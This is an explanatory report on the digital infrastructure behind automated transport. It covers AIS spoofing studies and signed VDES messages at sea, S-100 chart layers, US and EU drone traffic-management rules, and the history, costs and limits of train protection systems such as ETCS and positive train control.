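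Raymaker and colleagues made the first worldwide measurement of large-scale spoofing at sea. They searched AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels, collected between late November 2024 and early February 2025, for impossible movements: speeds above 60 knots, positions on land, or jumps of more than 5 kilometres from the predicted track. They counted an episode only if at least 70 per cent of the reports in a 30-minute window were impossible. They then looked for places where many ships reported impossible movements at the same time, which rules out most cases of faulty transmitters or individual ships falsifying their own positions.

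They found 31 such zones, 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. Only 2,663 vessels worldwide, or 0.7 per cent, had an episode, and the median episode lasted 40 minutes. The rate is much higher in some waters, and the method misses any displacement under 5 kilometres. The count also depends on the definition. In the Gulf of Mexico, the strict rule flagged 13 vessels at the peak, and a looser one flagged 1,196.

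One zone was in the Red Sea off Sudan, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 after spoofing and stayed stuck for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues found that other ships had appeared on the same false line in January, with latitudes matching to the fifth decimal place. Somebody monitoring AIS data could therefore have warned the crew months earlier.

The 2026 war with Iran made interference much more common. Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking data, counted more than 1,650 affected ships in the Gulf on 7 March. Another Windward summary gives more than 1,100 in the Gulf for the first two weeks of the war, and about 6,700 worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. The two Gulf figures are hard to reconcile, so they are best treated as rough estimates.

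GPS interference also occurs far from any war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a night in January when seven ships approaching Long Beach radioed about interference. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that interference disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio, and the crew had to climb and approach again from another direction. An analyst suspects that a ship with its own tracker off caused one of the two November waves, while a Danish naval officer blames Russia.

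Some vessels transmit no signal. In March 2026, more than 100 untracked vessels were moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Other vessels are not required to carry a transmitter. The international rule, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), covers passenger ships of any size, ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages and cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on domestic voyages. A small fishing boat therefore needs a transmitter only if national law requires one.

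An empty AIS display therefore doesn't mean that no vessels are nearby, so an autonomous ship also needs radar or cameras that work without AIS. Planners can measure how much local traffic AIS misses by running a shore radar for a few weeks and counting the contacts with no matching AIS track.

### Signing the messages

In May 2026 IMO agreed to let ships carry the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) instead of AIS. The change takes effect on 1 January 2028 unless enough governments object. AIS is one of the four components of VDES, so ships with older AIS sets can still receive the position of a ship using VDES. The other three carry short messages for particular uses, larger amounts of data between ships and shore, and data by satellite. IMO's performance standards recommend that the equipment be able to check digital signatures and authenticate AIS messages.

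To sign a message, the sender combines it with a secret key to produce a short code. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits the message, but only the holder of the secret key could have produced it. The sender also signs the time of transmission, so an attacker can't record a genuine message and later pass it off as new.

*Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* (2026) describes a test by the lighthouse authorities of the UK and Ireland near the busy port of Felixstowe in September 2024. They broadcast a signed AIS message describing a virtual north cardinal mark, a buoy that appears only on chart displays, showing that ships should pass north of it. The signature is 512 bits long, three times the length of a position report, and would crowd the AIS channels if every ship sent one, so they sent it separately on a VDES data channel.

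The engineers then simulated an attack by broadcasting an unsigned copy of the message that changed the north mark to a south mark. The ship's own AIS set and chart display switched to the false mark. A test receiver on the same ship, which could read the signature, verified the genuine message and kept displaying the north mark.

Digital signatures would stop a stranger from impersonating a lighthouse authority, or a ship whose key is secure, but they only establish who sent a message. A ship with a spoofed satellite receiver would still sign a false position, and so would a tanker whose owner wants to hide it. Somebody also has to issue keys to real ships and cancel them when the ships are scrapped. IMO's authentication requirement is two lines long and specifies neither a signature method nor an issuer. Hundreds of ships are already on false registers, so issuing the keys may be harder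 than the cryptography.

The transition will also be long, because VDES is optional. As long as most honest ships still send unsigned messages, a receiver can't safely ignore them. An early adopter can prove its own identity but learns little about anyone else's. Authorities could start with virtual buoys, because they have few senders and no lookout can check them by eye.

Spoofed satellite signals need a different fix, a second source of position. Crews can find their position using radar and the shape of the coast, so a crewless ship needs software that does the same. The ship should also compare other ships' AIS positions with its own radar and slow down when the two don't match.

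### Charts that a machine can combine

A ship needs data on the seabed as well as on traffic. Suppose the chart gives a depth of 12 metres, the tide adds 1.8 metres and the ship's draught is 12.5 metres. The clearance under the keel is 1.3 metres. But if the tide is measured from a level half a metre below the chart's zero, the real clearance is only 0.8 metres. A navigator may know about such differences, but a machine needs the reference level to be recorded in the same way in both data sets.

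The current chart format, S-57, dates from 1992. Its successor, S-100, is a common framework for layers of data that a chart display can combine. Seven layers came into force in January 2026, according to IHO's *The S-100 framework is now operational* (2026). They cover charts, detailed seabed depths, water levels, currents, navigational warnings, under-keel clearance and a catalogue of products.

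Ships will adopt S-100 slowly. New electronic chart displays have been allowed to follow the standard that includes it since 1 January 2026, and every new installation must do so from 1 January 2029, but existing displays can stay. UKHO (2025), the British chart-making office, expected the first approved S-100 displays to go on sale in 2028. Testing is one reason for the delay. IHO's *Standards in Force* dates the current test data for the new displays to 12 November 2026, ten months after the first layers.

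For some years the new displays will read both formats, which the industry calls "dual fuel". Winchester writes in *Navigating the Future*, an article from the ship insurer West, that S-57 will be withdrawn after 2029. UKHO gives no withdrawal date, and it is probably the more reliable source because it produces the charts.

The early results are encouraging but limited. IHO reports that in a New Zealand channel with strong currents, detailed seabed data improved scores for emergency decision-making by 58 per cent over S-57 charts. The scores came partly from surveys and debriefings, and IHO doesn't give the number of participants. They also measure how well people used the data, so the improvement may not carry over to software.

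### Choosing how strict and how open to be

A single mandatory format lets every receiver decode every sender's messages. The United States allowed two formats for ADS-B, adding a second frequency, 978 megahertz, for aircraft that stay below 18,000 feet. An aircraft that receives on only one frequency depends on ground stations to rebroadcast traffic from the other, so it can miss that traffic at low altitude, where the ground network's coverage is poor. But a single format is hard to improve. VDES and S-100 seem to offer a reasonable compromise, in which everyone keeps sending or reading the old core while newer equipment adds to it.

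Designers need to settle the meanings of identity, position, time and units early, because every receiver relies on them and changing them later would be dangerous. Other data fields can be defined later if the designers leave room for them. *AIVDM decoding*, a technical guide for programmers, describes AIS revisions that gave meanings to spare bits. IHO also publishes new editions before they take effect, so that manufacturers can prepare. Even so, new installations will not have to support the successor to the 1992 chart format until 2029, 37 years after the original. A planner who expects to fix an early mistake in the next edition should allow for that kind of delay.

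Openness matters for both the specification and the data. ITU's AIS specification is free, but *AIVDM decoding* describes the format that connects AIS sets to other equipment as proprietary and expensive, which makes it harder for outsiders to write or check software. Raymaker and colleagues needed a commercial data feed because no public feed covers the world. They could repeat their Gulf of Mexico and Copenhagen findings with free American and Danish data, so other researchers can check those findings.

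The argument for restricting access to position data is that they also help attackers. Ships must keep AIS on except where international agreements protect navigational information. But restricting the archives gives limited protection while anyone nearby can receive the broadcasts. A sensible default is to make the specification free and the data public, perhaps with a delay in dangerous waters, and to give investigators immediate full access.

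### Testing two suppliers' equipment together

Two products can each pass a test against the standard and still fail together, because their makers read an unclear clause differently. A planner therefore has to test the combination, and can do so in this order:

1. Give each product reference data with known correct answers. IHO publishes such data for chart displays, including a set for old charts in new displays.
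2. Send messages from supplier A's transmitter to supplier B's receiver, then swap them. Five suppliers make 20 such pairings.
3. Send awkward values. In AIS, a speed value of 1,023 means "not available", but a careless program will read it as 102.3 knots. A latitude of 91° also means "not available".
4. Send messages from older editions, then unsigned ones, replayed ones and ones with a bad signature.
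5. Repeat the test in real traffic, and again after every software update.

The lighthouse trial included a small test of this kind. A transceiver from CML Microcircuits sent the message, and a Saab AIS set and a Sperry Marine chart display both showed it correctly.

The planner should set the pass mark before the test, for example that every field must be identical at both ends. The test also needs enough messages to show that errors are rare. If 3,000 independent messages pass without an error, the true error rate is probably below one in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. A ship that sends a report every 10 seconds needs more than eight hours to produce that many.

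Equipment can also go wrong after installation. The IMO requires an annual test of each ship's AIS or VDES. An approved surveyor or testing facility checks the programmed identity, the connections to other sensors and the radio signal. A ship could still broadcast a wrong identity for up to a year between tests, so ports should compare each arriving ship's broadcast with its papers.

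## Setting up automated traffic services for drones

Unlike AIS, drone traffic management (UTM) starts with each drone's planned route. Before take-off, each operator shares which airspace its drone will occupy and when, and software checks the plans for conflicts. Governments are writing this system into law while most drones must still stay within sight of their pilots. This is the clearest current attempt to legislate digital infrastructure before autonomous operation becomes routine.

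In August 2025 the FAA proposed US rules for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in which nobody on the ground watches the aircraft directly. Part 108 would govern the operators, and Part 146 the companies that run the traffic services. Neither is in force. The FAA sent the final version to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, but it was still under review on 8 December, a day after Congress's deadline for issuing it, as Ryan reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). The proposal had also come out nearly 11 months late.

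### Why controllers cannot manage small drones by radio

Controllers keep aircraft apart by watching them on a display and talking to their pilots. A small drone has no pilot on board and usually doesn't appear on the display. US rules generally bar small drones from broadcasting their position by ADS-B. FAA officials explain in *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, that this is partly because so many drones could saturate the frequency. The FAA had forecast that the US commercial drone fleet would pass one million by the end of 2025.

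Suppose operators in one city make 3,000 deliveries over a ten-hour day, or 300 an hour. If each flight needed one minute of conversation with a controller, the city would generate 300 minutes of talk every hour, enough to fill five radio channels without a pause. By contrast, software on an ordinary computer can compare all 44,850 pairs of those 300 flight plans almost instantly.

### One delivery, step by step

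Suppose a pharmacy wants to send medicine by drone to a house 6 kilometres away. It first registers the drone with the FAA, which links a registration number to the owner's name and address. An investigator who finds the drone in someone's garden can use the number to identify the owner.

In flight, the drone identifies itself by Remote ID, a short-range broadcast over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Under the current US rule, about once a second it sends an identifier, its position, height and speed, and the position of the control station. Police can use the broadcast to find the operator. But Remote ID is poorly suited to keeping aircraft apart, and FAA officials told GAO that they did not design it for that. One researcher found that some beacons that meet the FAA's standard have enough range for a crewed aircraft to avoid the drone, while others reach only a fraction as far. In 2024 GAO recommended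 that the FAA find a way to provide live drone positions over a network, and a year later the agency was still working on it.

The pharmacy's software then files the route. It divides the route into blocks of airspace, each with a floor, a ceiling, a start time and an end time. It sends these to a traffic service, which exchanges plans with the services that other operators use. Two blocks conflict if they overlap horizontally, vertically and in time. Their height or time ranges overlap if each begins before the other ends.

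In this example, another operator's drone will cross the pharmacy's route at right angles. Both drones fly at 20 metres per second, and each operator reserves a block 200 metres square around the crossing. A drone needs 10 seconds to fly through the block, and its operator adds a margin of 15 seconds before and after.

| | Pharmacy's drone | Other drone |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | East | North |
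| Reaches the middle of the crossing | 14:02:30 | 14:02:50 |
| Time reserved | 14:02:10 to 14:02:50 | 14:02:30 to 14:03:10 |
| Height reserved | 200 to 260 feet | 230 to 290 feet |

The reservations overlap by 20 seconds and 30 feet, so the service reports a conflict. If the pharmacy filed first and the services work on a first-come, first-served basis, the other operator has to change its plan. It can take off 30 seconds later or fly between 270 and 330 feet.

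If both drones had kept to their original plans, they would have passed about 280 metres apart. But if the pharmacy's drone had left 20 seconds late, both would have reached the crossing at the same time. Wide margins protect against such delays but reduce how many drones can share the airspace. Operators that can predict their flights more precisely can safely use smaller blocks.

During the flight, the service compares the drone's reported position with its reserved blocks, a check called conformance monitoring. If a headwind keeps the pharmacy's drone in the crossing after 14:02:50, the service alerts the pharmacy and the services handling nearby flights. The pharmacy can file a revised plan, and the other operator can hold its drone back.

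A drone needs a fallback state for serious faults, such as a lost radio link. A train can brake and wait for help, but a drone's battery will run out, so its fallback must include somewhere to land. The drone might return to the pharmacy or descend to a site chosen in advance. Meanwhile, its traffic service alerts the other services to the airspace it might enter, so that they can route their drones around it.

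None of these checks covers a helicopter whose pilot hasn't shared a plan with the drone services, so the drone or its operator has to detect the helicopter. At one company that GAO visited, staff watch ADS-B signals from crewed aircraft and redirect their drones. Some drones can detect and avoid aircraft automatically.

### What Parts 108 and 146 would require

Part 108 would let drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), including their loads, fly at or below 400 feet, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. They would take off from designated sites with controlled access. Each operator would need the FAA's approval for the area where it wants to fly, and would have to estimate its number of daily flights, ensure adequate radio coverage and plan for losing contact with a drone.

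Operators with small fleets and lower-risk flights would apply for a permit. Those with larger fleets, or with heavier or faster drones, would need a certificate, which involves a longer review and closer supervision afterwards. The table shows the main items in each application, drawn from the FAA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025).

| Application item | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the operations supervisor | Yes | Yes |
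| Type and area of operation | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft types and company manuals | Yes | Yes |
| Plans for keeping records and reporting events | Yes | Yes |
| Training programme | No | Yes |
| Assessments of communication and ground risks | No | Yes |
| Safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards | No | Yes |
| Plan for staff duty and rest | No | Yes |
| Procedures for hazardous materials and for flying with broken equipment | No | Yes |

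The operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, while flight coordinators would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's licence. Responsibility would therefore move from a licensed individual to a company and its named supervisor, which makes sense if software does most of the flying. The company would have to report lost links, unplanned landings, traffic service failures and any flight that causes more than $500 of property damage.

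Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards the FAA has accepted, and the drones would not need traditional airworthiness certificates. In return, manufacturers would have to correct safety problems after sale, give documents to accident investigators on request, and let the FAA inspect their facilities and watch tests.

The proposal divides the ground into five categories by population density. Restrictions would tighten with each denser category, and drones could not fly over large open-air crowds. According to the consultancy TTP, operators would have to use conflict checks and conformance monitoring in controlled airspace and over areas in the third category or above. A survey drone over empty farmland might not need either service.

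Part 146 would regulate the companies that provide these traffic services, under the name "automated data service providers". A company would first have to obtain a certificate by showing how it trains staff, reports problems, controls quality and manages changes. It would then need a separate authorisation for each service. For a conflict-checking service, for example, it would have to state the minimum performance required and prove that the service achieves it. The service would also have to follow a published industry standard, and its software updates would have to follow FAA procedures.

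Each service would also have to exchange data with others and authenticate its messages, probably with digital signatures, so that a company could not deny having sent a faulty plan.

An operator could supply its own traffic service instead of buying one. The operator would go through the same approval process as an outside supplier, according to the National Business Aviation Association's *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025). This option suits a company such as Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery business, which already runs its own conflict-checking service, as Unmanned Airspace's *FAA “authorises UTM-based multi-operator BVLOS flights in Dallas ahead of schedule”* explains.

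Letting drone operators supply their own traffic services has two risks. A fault in shared software could affect both the planned route and the check on it. Railways avoid this problem by separating automatic driving from train protection. A large operator could also reserve more airspace than it needs, which would delay its competitors under a first-come, first-served rule. Common standards make the plans comparable, but somebody still has to audit how operators use them. A good first step would be to count how often each operator reserves blocks of airspace and then doesn't fly through them.

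### Who gives way to whom

Drones must currently give way to all other aircraft. Part 108 would give them priority over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions that the FAA lists in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). A drone would still have to give way to a crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative, or that is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. It would also have to give way to crewed aircraft in the controlled airspace around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas.

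The change would mainly affect pilots of gliders, crop dusters and other aircraft that fly low without ADS-B. They would have to give way to small drones that they can barely see and may have no equipment to detect. An advisory committee recommended something similar in 2022. The FAA told GAO that this recommendation overlooked the limitations of such aircraft, and of police and military flights that may switch their ADS-B off.

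Supporters can reply that ADS-B works much better than the alternatives. One drone company told GAO that it detects broadcasting aircraft a few miles away. A drone that detects a helicopter three miles away has about 69 seconds to move if the two are closing at 70 metres per second. Cameras can mistake birds for aircraft, and microphones pick up wind and traffic noise. Extra sensors also add weight, which makes a drone more dangerous if it hits something.

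The pilots' association AOPA wants to keep the existing priorities and require drones to detect all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast. Relying on broadcasts would leave drones exposed to the GPS jamming and spoofing that already affect ships, so AOPA has a strong case for a second sensor. FAA officials told GAO that other sensors would still work during such interference. But requiring a second sensor is only useful if it can detect aircraft early enough, and commenters told the FAA that the necessary equipment is too expensive and unproven.

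More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments the FAA counted discussed the right-of-way change. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet, but decided against it because of the cost. It hoped instead that pilots could keep the right of way by buying a cheap portable device. GAO found that no manufacturer had produced one type of low-cost beacon for which the FAA already had standards. In 2024 tests of portable ADS-B devices, the signal weakened depending on the aircraft's structure and on where and how the pilot mounted the device.

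In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days. It asked, among other things, whether suitable devices were available and, if not, how soon manufacturers could supply them. The FAA had therefore proposed the new right-of-way rule before it knew whether pilots could buy the equipment they would need. It would be safer to approve a device, wait until pilots can buy it, and only then change who gives way.

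### Europe designates the airspace first

The European Union already has a law for drone traffic services, Commission Implementing Regulation 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023. Its name for these services is U-space. Each member state decides where to designate U-space airspace, after assessing the risks there. Inside it, most drone operators must use four services:

- Network identification shares the drone's identity and position over a network, so its range does not depend on a short radio broadcast.
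- Geo-awareness supplies current airspace limits and restrictions.
- Flight authorisation checks a plan against other plans before take-off.
- Traffic information warns the operator of other aircraft nearby, including crewed ones.

Member states can add weather information and conformance monitoring, but the regulation does not require either everywhere. The American proposal would require conformance monitoring wherever an operator has to use conflict checks. Europe's approach seems weaker here, because checking a plan before take-off is much less useful if nobody checks whether the drone follows it.

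Europe handles crewed aircraft more directly. In U-space airspace where controllers provide no service, a companion regulation requires crewed aircraft to be electronically visible to the drone services. Pilots therefore need the equipment only in those areas, whereas under the American proposal, pilots who don't broadcast would lose priority across most low-level airspace. The European rule is less of a burden on pilots as long as the designated areas are small, but the burden would grow as countries designate more.

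European services must also give priority to police, medical, search-and-rescue and similar flights. Jason Day, who writes about public safety for the trade outlet Autonomy Global, complains that the American proposal gives emergency services no clear way to get priority.

The regulation does not require countries to designate a minimum amount of airspace, nor does it set a deadline for doing so. Designation began slowly, so Europe has had detailed rules in force but little airspace where they applied. The area designated and the number of flights within it are therefore better measures of progress than the date the law took effect.

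### Waivers came before the rules

The United States has years of experience with commercial drone flights, although its rules are unfinished. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) dates the first exemptions for commercial drones to 2014, registration to 2015, general rules for small drones to 2016 and the Remote ID rule to 2021. The FAA issued exemptions for flights beyond visual line of sight in 2023, two years before it proposed Part 108. By December 2025 it had approved more than 1,000 waivers for such flights, according to GAO. A waiver lets one operator depart from a rule after explaining how it will fly safely, including how it will detect and avoid other aircraft.

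The FAA calls this a "crawl-walk-run approach". It builds infrastructure alongside deployment, although each operator had to satisfy the FAA before flying. Registration and Remote ID, which mainly support accountability, were in place before most of these flights, but certified traffic services and a common rule for avoiding crewed aircraft were not.

The waivers did help the FAA work out what to regulate. In July 2024 it authorised Wing and another delivery company, Zipline, to share airspace around Dallas. FAA (2024) describes this as the first time several commercial drone operators were authorised to fly in the same US airspace, with the companies managing the traffic under FAA oversight. According to GAO, the FAA later concluded from the Dallas evaluation that industry could "effectively self govern many aspects" of a traffic system. This helped shape the proposal.

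In June 2026 Wing and a third company, Flytrex, reported thousands of automatically separated flights a month in the Dallas area with no airspace conflicts, according to Unmanned Airspace. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the companies themselves, which gave no exact number of flights. Even if they completed 3,000 flights a month for a year, or 36,000 in total, without a conflict, the true rate could still be as high as one in 12,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a national system with a million flights a year would have about 80 conflicts. The result also concerns drones that share their plans, so it provides little evidence about the risk to a helicopter that doesn't.

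Other problems remain because the early flights mostly avoided them. The Dallas evaluation took place below 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace. In August 2026 the FAA announced a programme to study drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, as Daleo reports in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (2026). In the long term, the FAA plans for all aircraft to share their positions electronically, with the first systems working by about 2035. GAO found that the agency had not assigned responsibilities or set technical milestones for getting drones and crewed aircraft to communicate with each other.

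The waivers also gave their holders interests that the final rule must address. Most waivers rely on receiving ADS-B, so a requirement to detect every aircraft would force many operators to refit. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, argues that case-by-case approval produced new uses but limited their growth. AUVSI now wants a clear route into the new system for companies that already hold waivers. Day fears that public-safety agencies would have to qualify again despite their successful records.

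Regulators elsewhere could avoid some of this by attaching conditions to each waiver from the start. An expiry date would make it easier to move operators to the eventual rules. If operators also had to report flight hours, lost links and close encounters in a common format, the regulator could calculate accident and failure rates across all waiver holders instead of relying on what companies choose to announce.

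## Installing protection that can overrule the driver or pilot

A drone traffic service can warn an operator that a drone has left its reserved airspace, but it cannot turn the drone around. Many trains and airliners have stronger protection from a separate system that checks a few limits and acts when the vehicle is about to cross one. On a train, the system applies the brakes, and on an airliner it gives the pilots an instruction they must follow even if a controller has told them to do something else.

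A protective system can be simple because it does so little. To enforce a stop point, it needs only the train's position and speed, the distance to the stop point and the strength of the brakes. None of these depends on whether a person or software is driving, so a railway can install train protection now to catch human errors and keep it when software takes over.

### Calculating when a train must brake

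Under ETCS, a train normally needs a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point. In the simplest version, beacons between the rails transmit the authority as the train passes over them. In the version most new projects use, a control centre sends it by radio. The train also receives the speed limits and gradients ahead, and its onboard computer combines these with the train's length and braking performance.

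Suppose a train is travelling at 160 km/h, or 44.4 metres per second, and can brake steadily at 0.7 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is its speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration:

44.4² ÷ (2 × 0.7) ≈ 1,410 metres

If the brakes take five seconds to take effect, the train covers another 220 metres at full speed, so it needs about 1,630 metres in total to stop. That is often further than a driver can see.

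The safe speed falls as the train gets closer to the stop point. Ignoring the delay, this train could be doing 135 km/h at 1,000 metres away, 95 km/h at 500 metres and 43 km/h at 100 metres. Plotted against distance, these speeds form a braking curve. ETCS calculates several curves, one inside another. The display first shows the driver a falling speed limit, then a warning sounds, and the brakes come on only if the driver has not slowed the train enough.

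The distance depends heavily on what the designers assume about the train and the track.

| Condition | Distance needed from 160 km/h |
|---|---|
| Level track, good grip | 1,630 m |
| Position uncertain by 55 m, as ETCS allows 1 km after a beacon | 1,690 m |
| Downhill gradient of 1 per cent | 1,860 m |
| Slippery rails that halve the deceleration | 3,040 m |

If designers assumed the rails were at their most slippery every day, trains would brake far too early and the line would carry fewer of them. But if they assume good grip, the protection can fail in autumn, because it can apply the brakes but can't make the rails less slippery. In October 2024 one passenger died when two passenger trains collided at Talerddig in mid-Wales, on a line that has ETCS, after one of them slid past its stopping point. Britain's rail accident investigators concluded that working sanding equipment, which improves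 grip, could have prevented the collision, as Carter (2026) reports in *RAIB says Talerddig crash could have been avoided, names nine recommendations*.

American positive train control (PTC) uses the same principle. A railroad's back office sends movement authorities and speed restrictions by radio, and equipment beside the track reports the state of signals and switches. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026), the onboard computer calculates its warning and braking curves from the train's speed and weight and the track's gradient and curvature. If the driver ignores the warning, PTC applies the ordinary brakes, then the emergency brakes if necessary. The driver cannot release the brakes until the train has stopped.

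### From Darien to the 2020 deadline

In August 1969, two Penn Central commuter trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, after one crew failed to wait in a siding for the other train. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the collision, told Congress that 4 people died and 43 were injured (NTSB (2019)). Belfer Center's *Positive Train Control* reports only two deaths, but the investigators' figure is probably more reliable. The NTSB began calling for automatic train control in 1970 and put it on its first list of most wanted safety improvements in 1990.

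By January 2021, the board had investigated 154 accidents that PTC would have prevented. They killed 305 people and injured 6,883. NTSB (2021) describes several of them. In 1996, a commuter train and an Amtrak train collided near Silver Spring, Maryland, killing 11 people. In 2003, a Chicago commuter train entered a 10 mph stretch at 68 mph and derailed, injuring 47. In 2005, two freight trains collided head-on in Mississippi, killing four crew members.

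The NTSB can recommend equipment but cannot require it, much like Britain's Board of Trade before 1889. The main objection to positive train control (PTC) was its cost. A 2004 analysis found that PTC's savings from preventing accidents would not cover its cost on the largest railroads, according to doc.surf's online encyclopedia entry *Positive train control*. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the rail regulator, later estimated that the costs would be about 20 times the safety benefits.

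On 12 September 2008 a commuter train driver near Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal while texting and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Five weeks later the president signed a law requiring positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015 on main lines with regular passenger trains, and on the largest railroads' main lines that carried certain toxic materials.

The Association of American Railroads' *Positive Train Control Key Facts* points out that the railroads had to develop much of the equipment from scratch. They also had to make it interoperable, so that one company's locomotive would respond correctly on another's track. In October 2015, two months before the deadline, Congress extended it to 2018 and allowed further extensions to 2020. FRA's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* records that the railroads finished on 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline,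 with PTC working on 57,536 route miles.

People died during the extra years it took to install positive train control (PTC). In December 2017, an Amtrak train derailed near DuPont, Washington, after entering a 30 mph curve at about 80 mph, killing three passengers. PTC was not yet working on that line. Installation also created risks. Two months later, two Amtrak crew members died near Cayce, South Carolina, when their train ran through a misaligned switch while the signals were off so that workers could install PTC.

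*Enhancing Canadian Railway Safety* (Rad, Soltaninejad and colleagues, 2024) puts the total cost at $14 billion, and Insurance Journal (2024) puts it at roughly $15 billion. That is about $250,000 per route mile.

The cost per life saved looks very high. The 305 deaths occurred over about 50 years, or about six a year. If PTC prevents six deaths a year for 25 years, building it will have cost about $100 million per death prevented. The US transport department valued a prevented death at about $13 million in 2023. This rough estimate leaves out injuries and damage, which would make PTC look better, and running costs, which would make it look worse. It also assumes that future accidents will resemble past ones, but a collision that released toxic gas in a city could kill far more people than any of the 154 did.

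### Results since 2020

The accident totals are hard to interpret. Rad and colleagues counted 10,598 accidents in the FRA's records from 2018 to 2022 and found PTC in effect in only 232 of them. But railroads were still installing PTC during those years, many accidents happen in yards that don't have it, and the count isn't adjusted for how far trains ran with and without it. More usefully, they found that human errors made up a smaller share of the accidents with PTC than of those without it, and mechanical and electrical failures a larger share. The difference could mean that PTC catches human errors, but it could also arise because PTC lines have different traffic.

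Rush and Moscoso (2026), two staff members of the railroads' trade association, report in *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* that the train accident rate has fallen by 31 per cent since 2005. That rate includes accidents caused by broken rails and other problems that PTC doesn't address. Mainline collisions had also already fallen by 91 per cent between 1975 and 2018, according to FRA data reported by the magazine *Trains*, so a later fall can be credited to PTC only if it exceeds what the older trend would have produced.

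A more direct measure is the number of PTC interventions that railroads can reasonably assume prevented an accident, which they must report every quarter, according to FRA's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024). The count still relies on the railroads' judgement, since a driver might have braked a second later anyway.

It is easier to establish which accidents PTC covers than what effect it has had. The law requires it to prevent four types of accident, but it cannot prevent several others.

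| Accident | Can PTC prevent it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collision after a train passes a stop signal | Yes | Chatsworth, 2008 |
| Derailment at excessive speed | Yes | Chicago, 2003 |
| Train enters a work zone without permission | Yes | None given here |
| Train runs through a wrongly set switch | Yes, when switched on | Folkston, Georgia, 2024, during a signal suspension |
| Train hits the one ahead at low speed | Often not | Easton, Pennsylvania, 2024 |
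| Train hits a car or person | No | 272 deaths at road crossings in 2022 |
| Brakes fail | No | Near Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2018 |

A railway that relies on automatic protection needs a substitute ready for when that protection is off. At Folkston, CSX had suspended the signals for maintenance, and a conductor working the switches by hand left one in the wrong position. A train then hit a parked train at about 28 mph. NTSB's *CSX Transportation Head-on Train Collision* (2025) criticises the company for not requiring trains to go slowly enough to stop within half the distance the crew could see.

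Near Cheyenne, PTC was active, but the emergency brakes failed to slow a freight train on a descent. It was travelling at least 56 mph when it struck the train ahead, killing two crew members, according to SMART Union's *Preliminary report issued by NTSB on accident*.

The Easton collision shows a subtler gap in PTC. Railroads often let a train follow another into the same section of track at "restricted speed", which means no more than 20 mph and slow enough to stop within half the driver's range of vision. PTC enforces only the 20 mph limit. The driver was doing 13 mph, but he was on a curve and didn't see the stationary train until it was about eight car lengths away. NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Multitrain Collision and Derailment* (2025) explains that PTC has too little information about where other trains are to detect this kind of threat. One possible solution is to put a satellite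 positioning unit at the rear of every train. Funk (2023) reports that the NTSB has recommended further work on this and on sensors that detect cars and people.

Low-speed collisions have continued. FRA's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) lists seven between February 2024 and May 2026 and warns that some crews treat the speed PTC enforces as the safe speed. Drivers who trust a partial safeguard may neglect the tasks it leaves to them.

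Congress chose PTC to prevent rare disasters on trains, but many more people die at road crossings, which PTC leaves out. NTSB's *Testimony before the Railroads, Pipelines, and Hazardous Materials Subcommittee* reports 272 crossing deaths in 2022. That is about 45 times the yearly average for the accidents PTC is meant to prevent.

PTC also breaks down. In 2023 it failed to start on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, and eight wider outages each affected several trains, according to the FRA's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024). The rules generally bar a train from leaving if PTC fails to start, which can strand passengers. The FRA therefore proposed letting trains run under speed limits for the first 24 hours of a wide outage, and then only at restricted speed. This would keep traffic moving while giving railroads a strong reason to repair the system quickly.

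### What drivers reported

For *Positive Train Control (PTC) Study* (Hooey, Marfise and colleagues, 2021), NASA researchers telephoned train crews who had reported a PTC problem to a confidential reporting system. Between September 2020 and March 2021, 40 of the 95 people with suitable reports completed the interview. Most worked for passenger railroads, and none worked for the largest freight railroads. Because everyone interviewed had already reported a problem, their answers show what goes wrong with PTC but not how often drivers in general have these problems.

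In 22 of the 40 cases PTC failed and the crew had to switch it off. In one case it failed at its most basic task, enforcing a stop signal. Thirty people said that at least once in the previous three months it had not enforced a restriction they knew about. Sometimes it picked up the speed limit for a neighbouring track.

Thirty-five people thought the alerts directed attention effectively, but 30 had found the system distracting in the previous three months. Some versions sounded an alert when the train could speed up, as well as when it had to slow down. Twenty-six people said their workload had increased, and nobody said it had fallen.

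Fifteen thought their training was inadequate, and several had learned only to switch the system off when it failed. A railway could fix this fairly cheaply by having drivers practise handling failures in a simulator before the system enters service.

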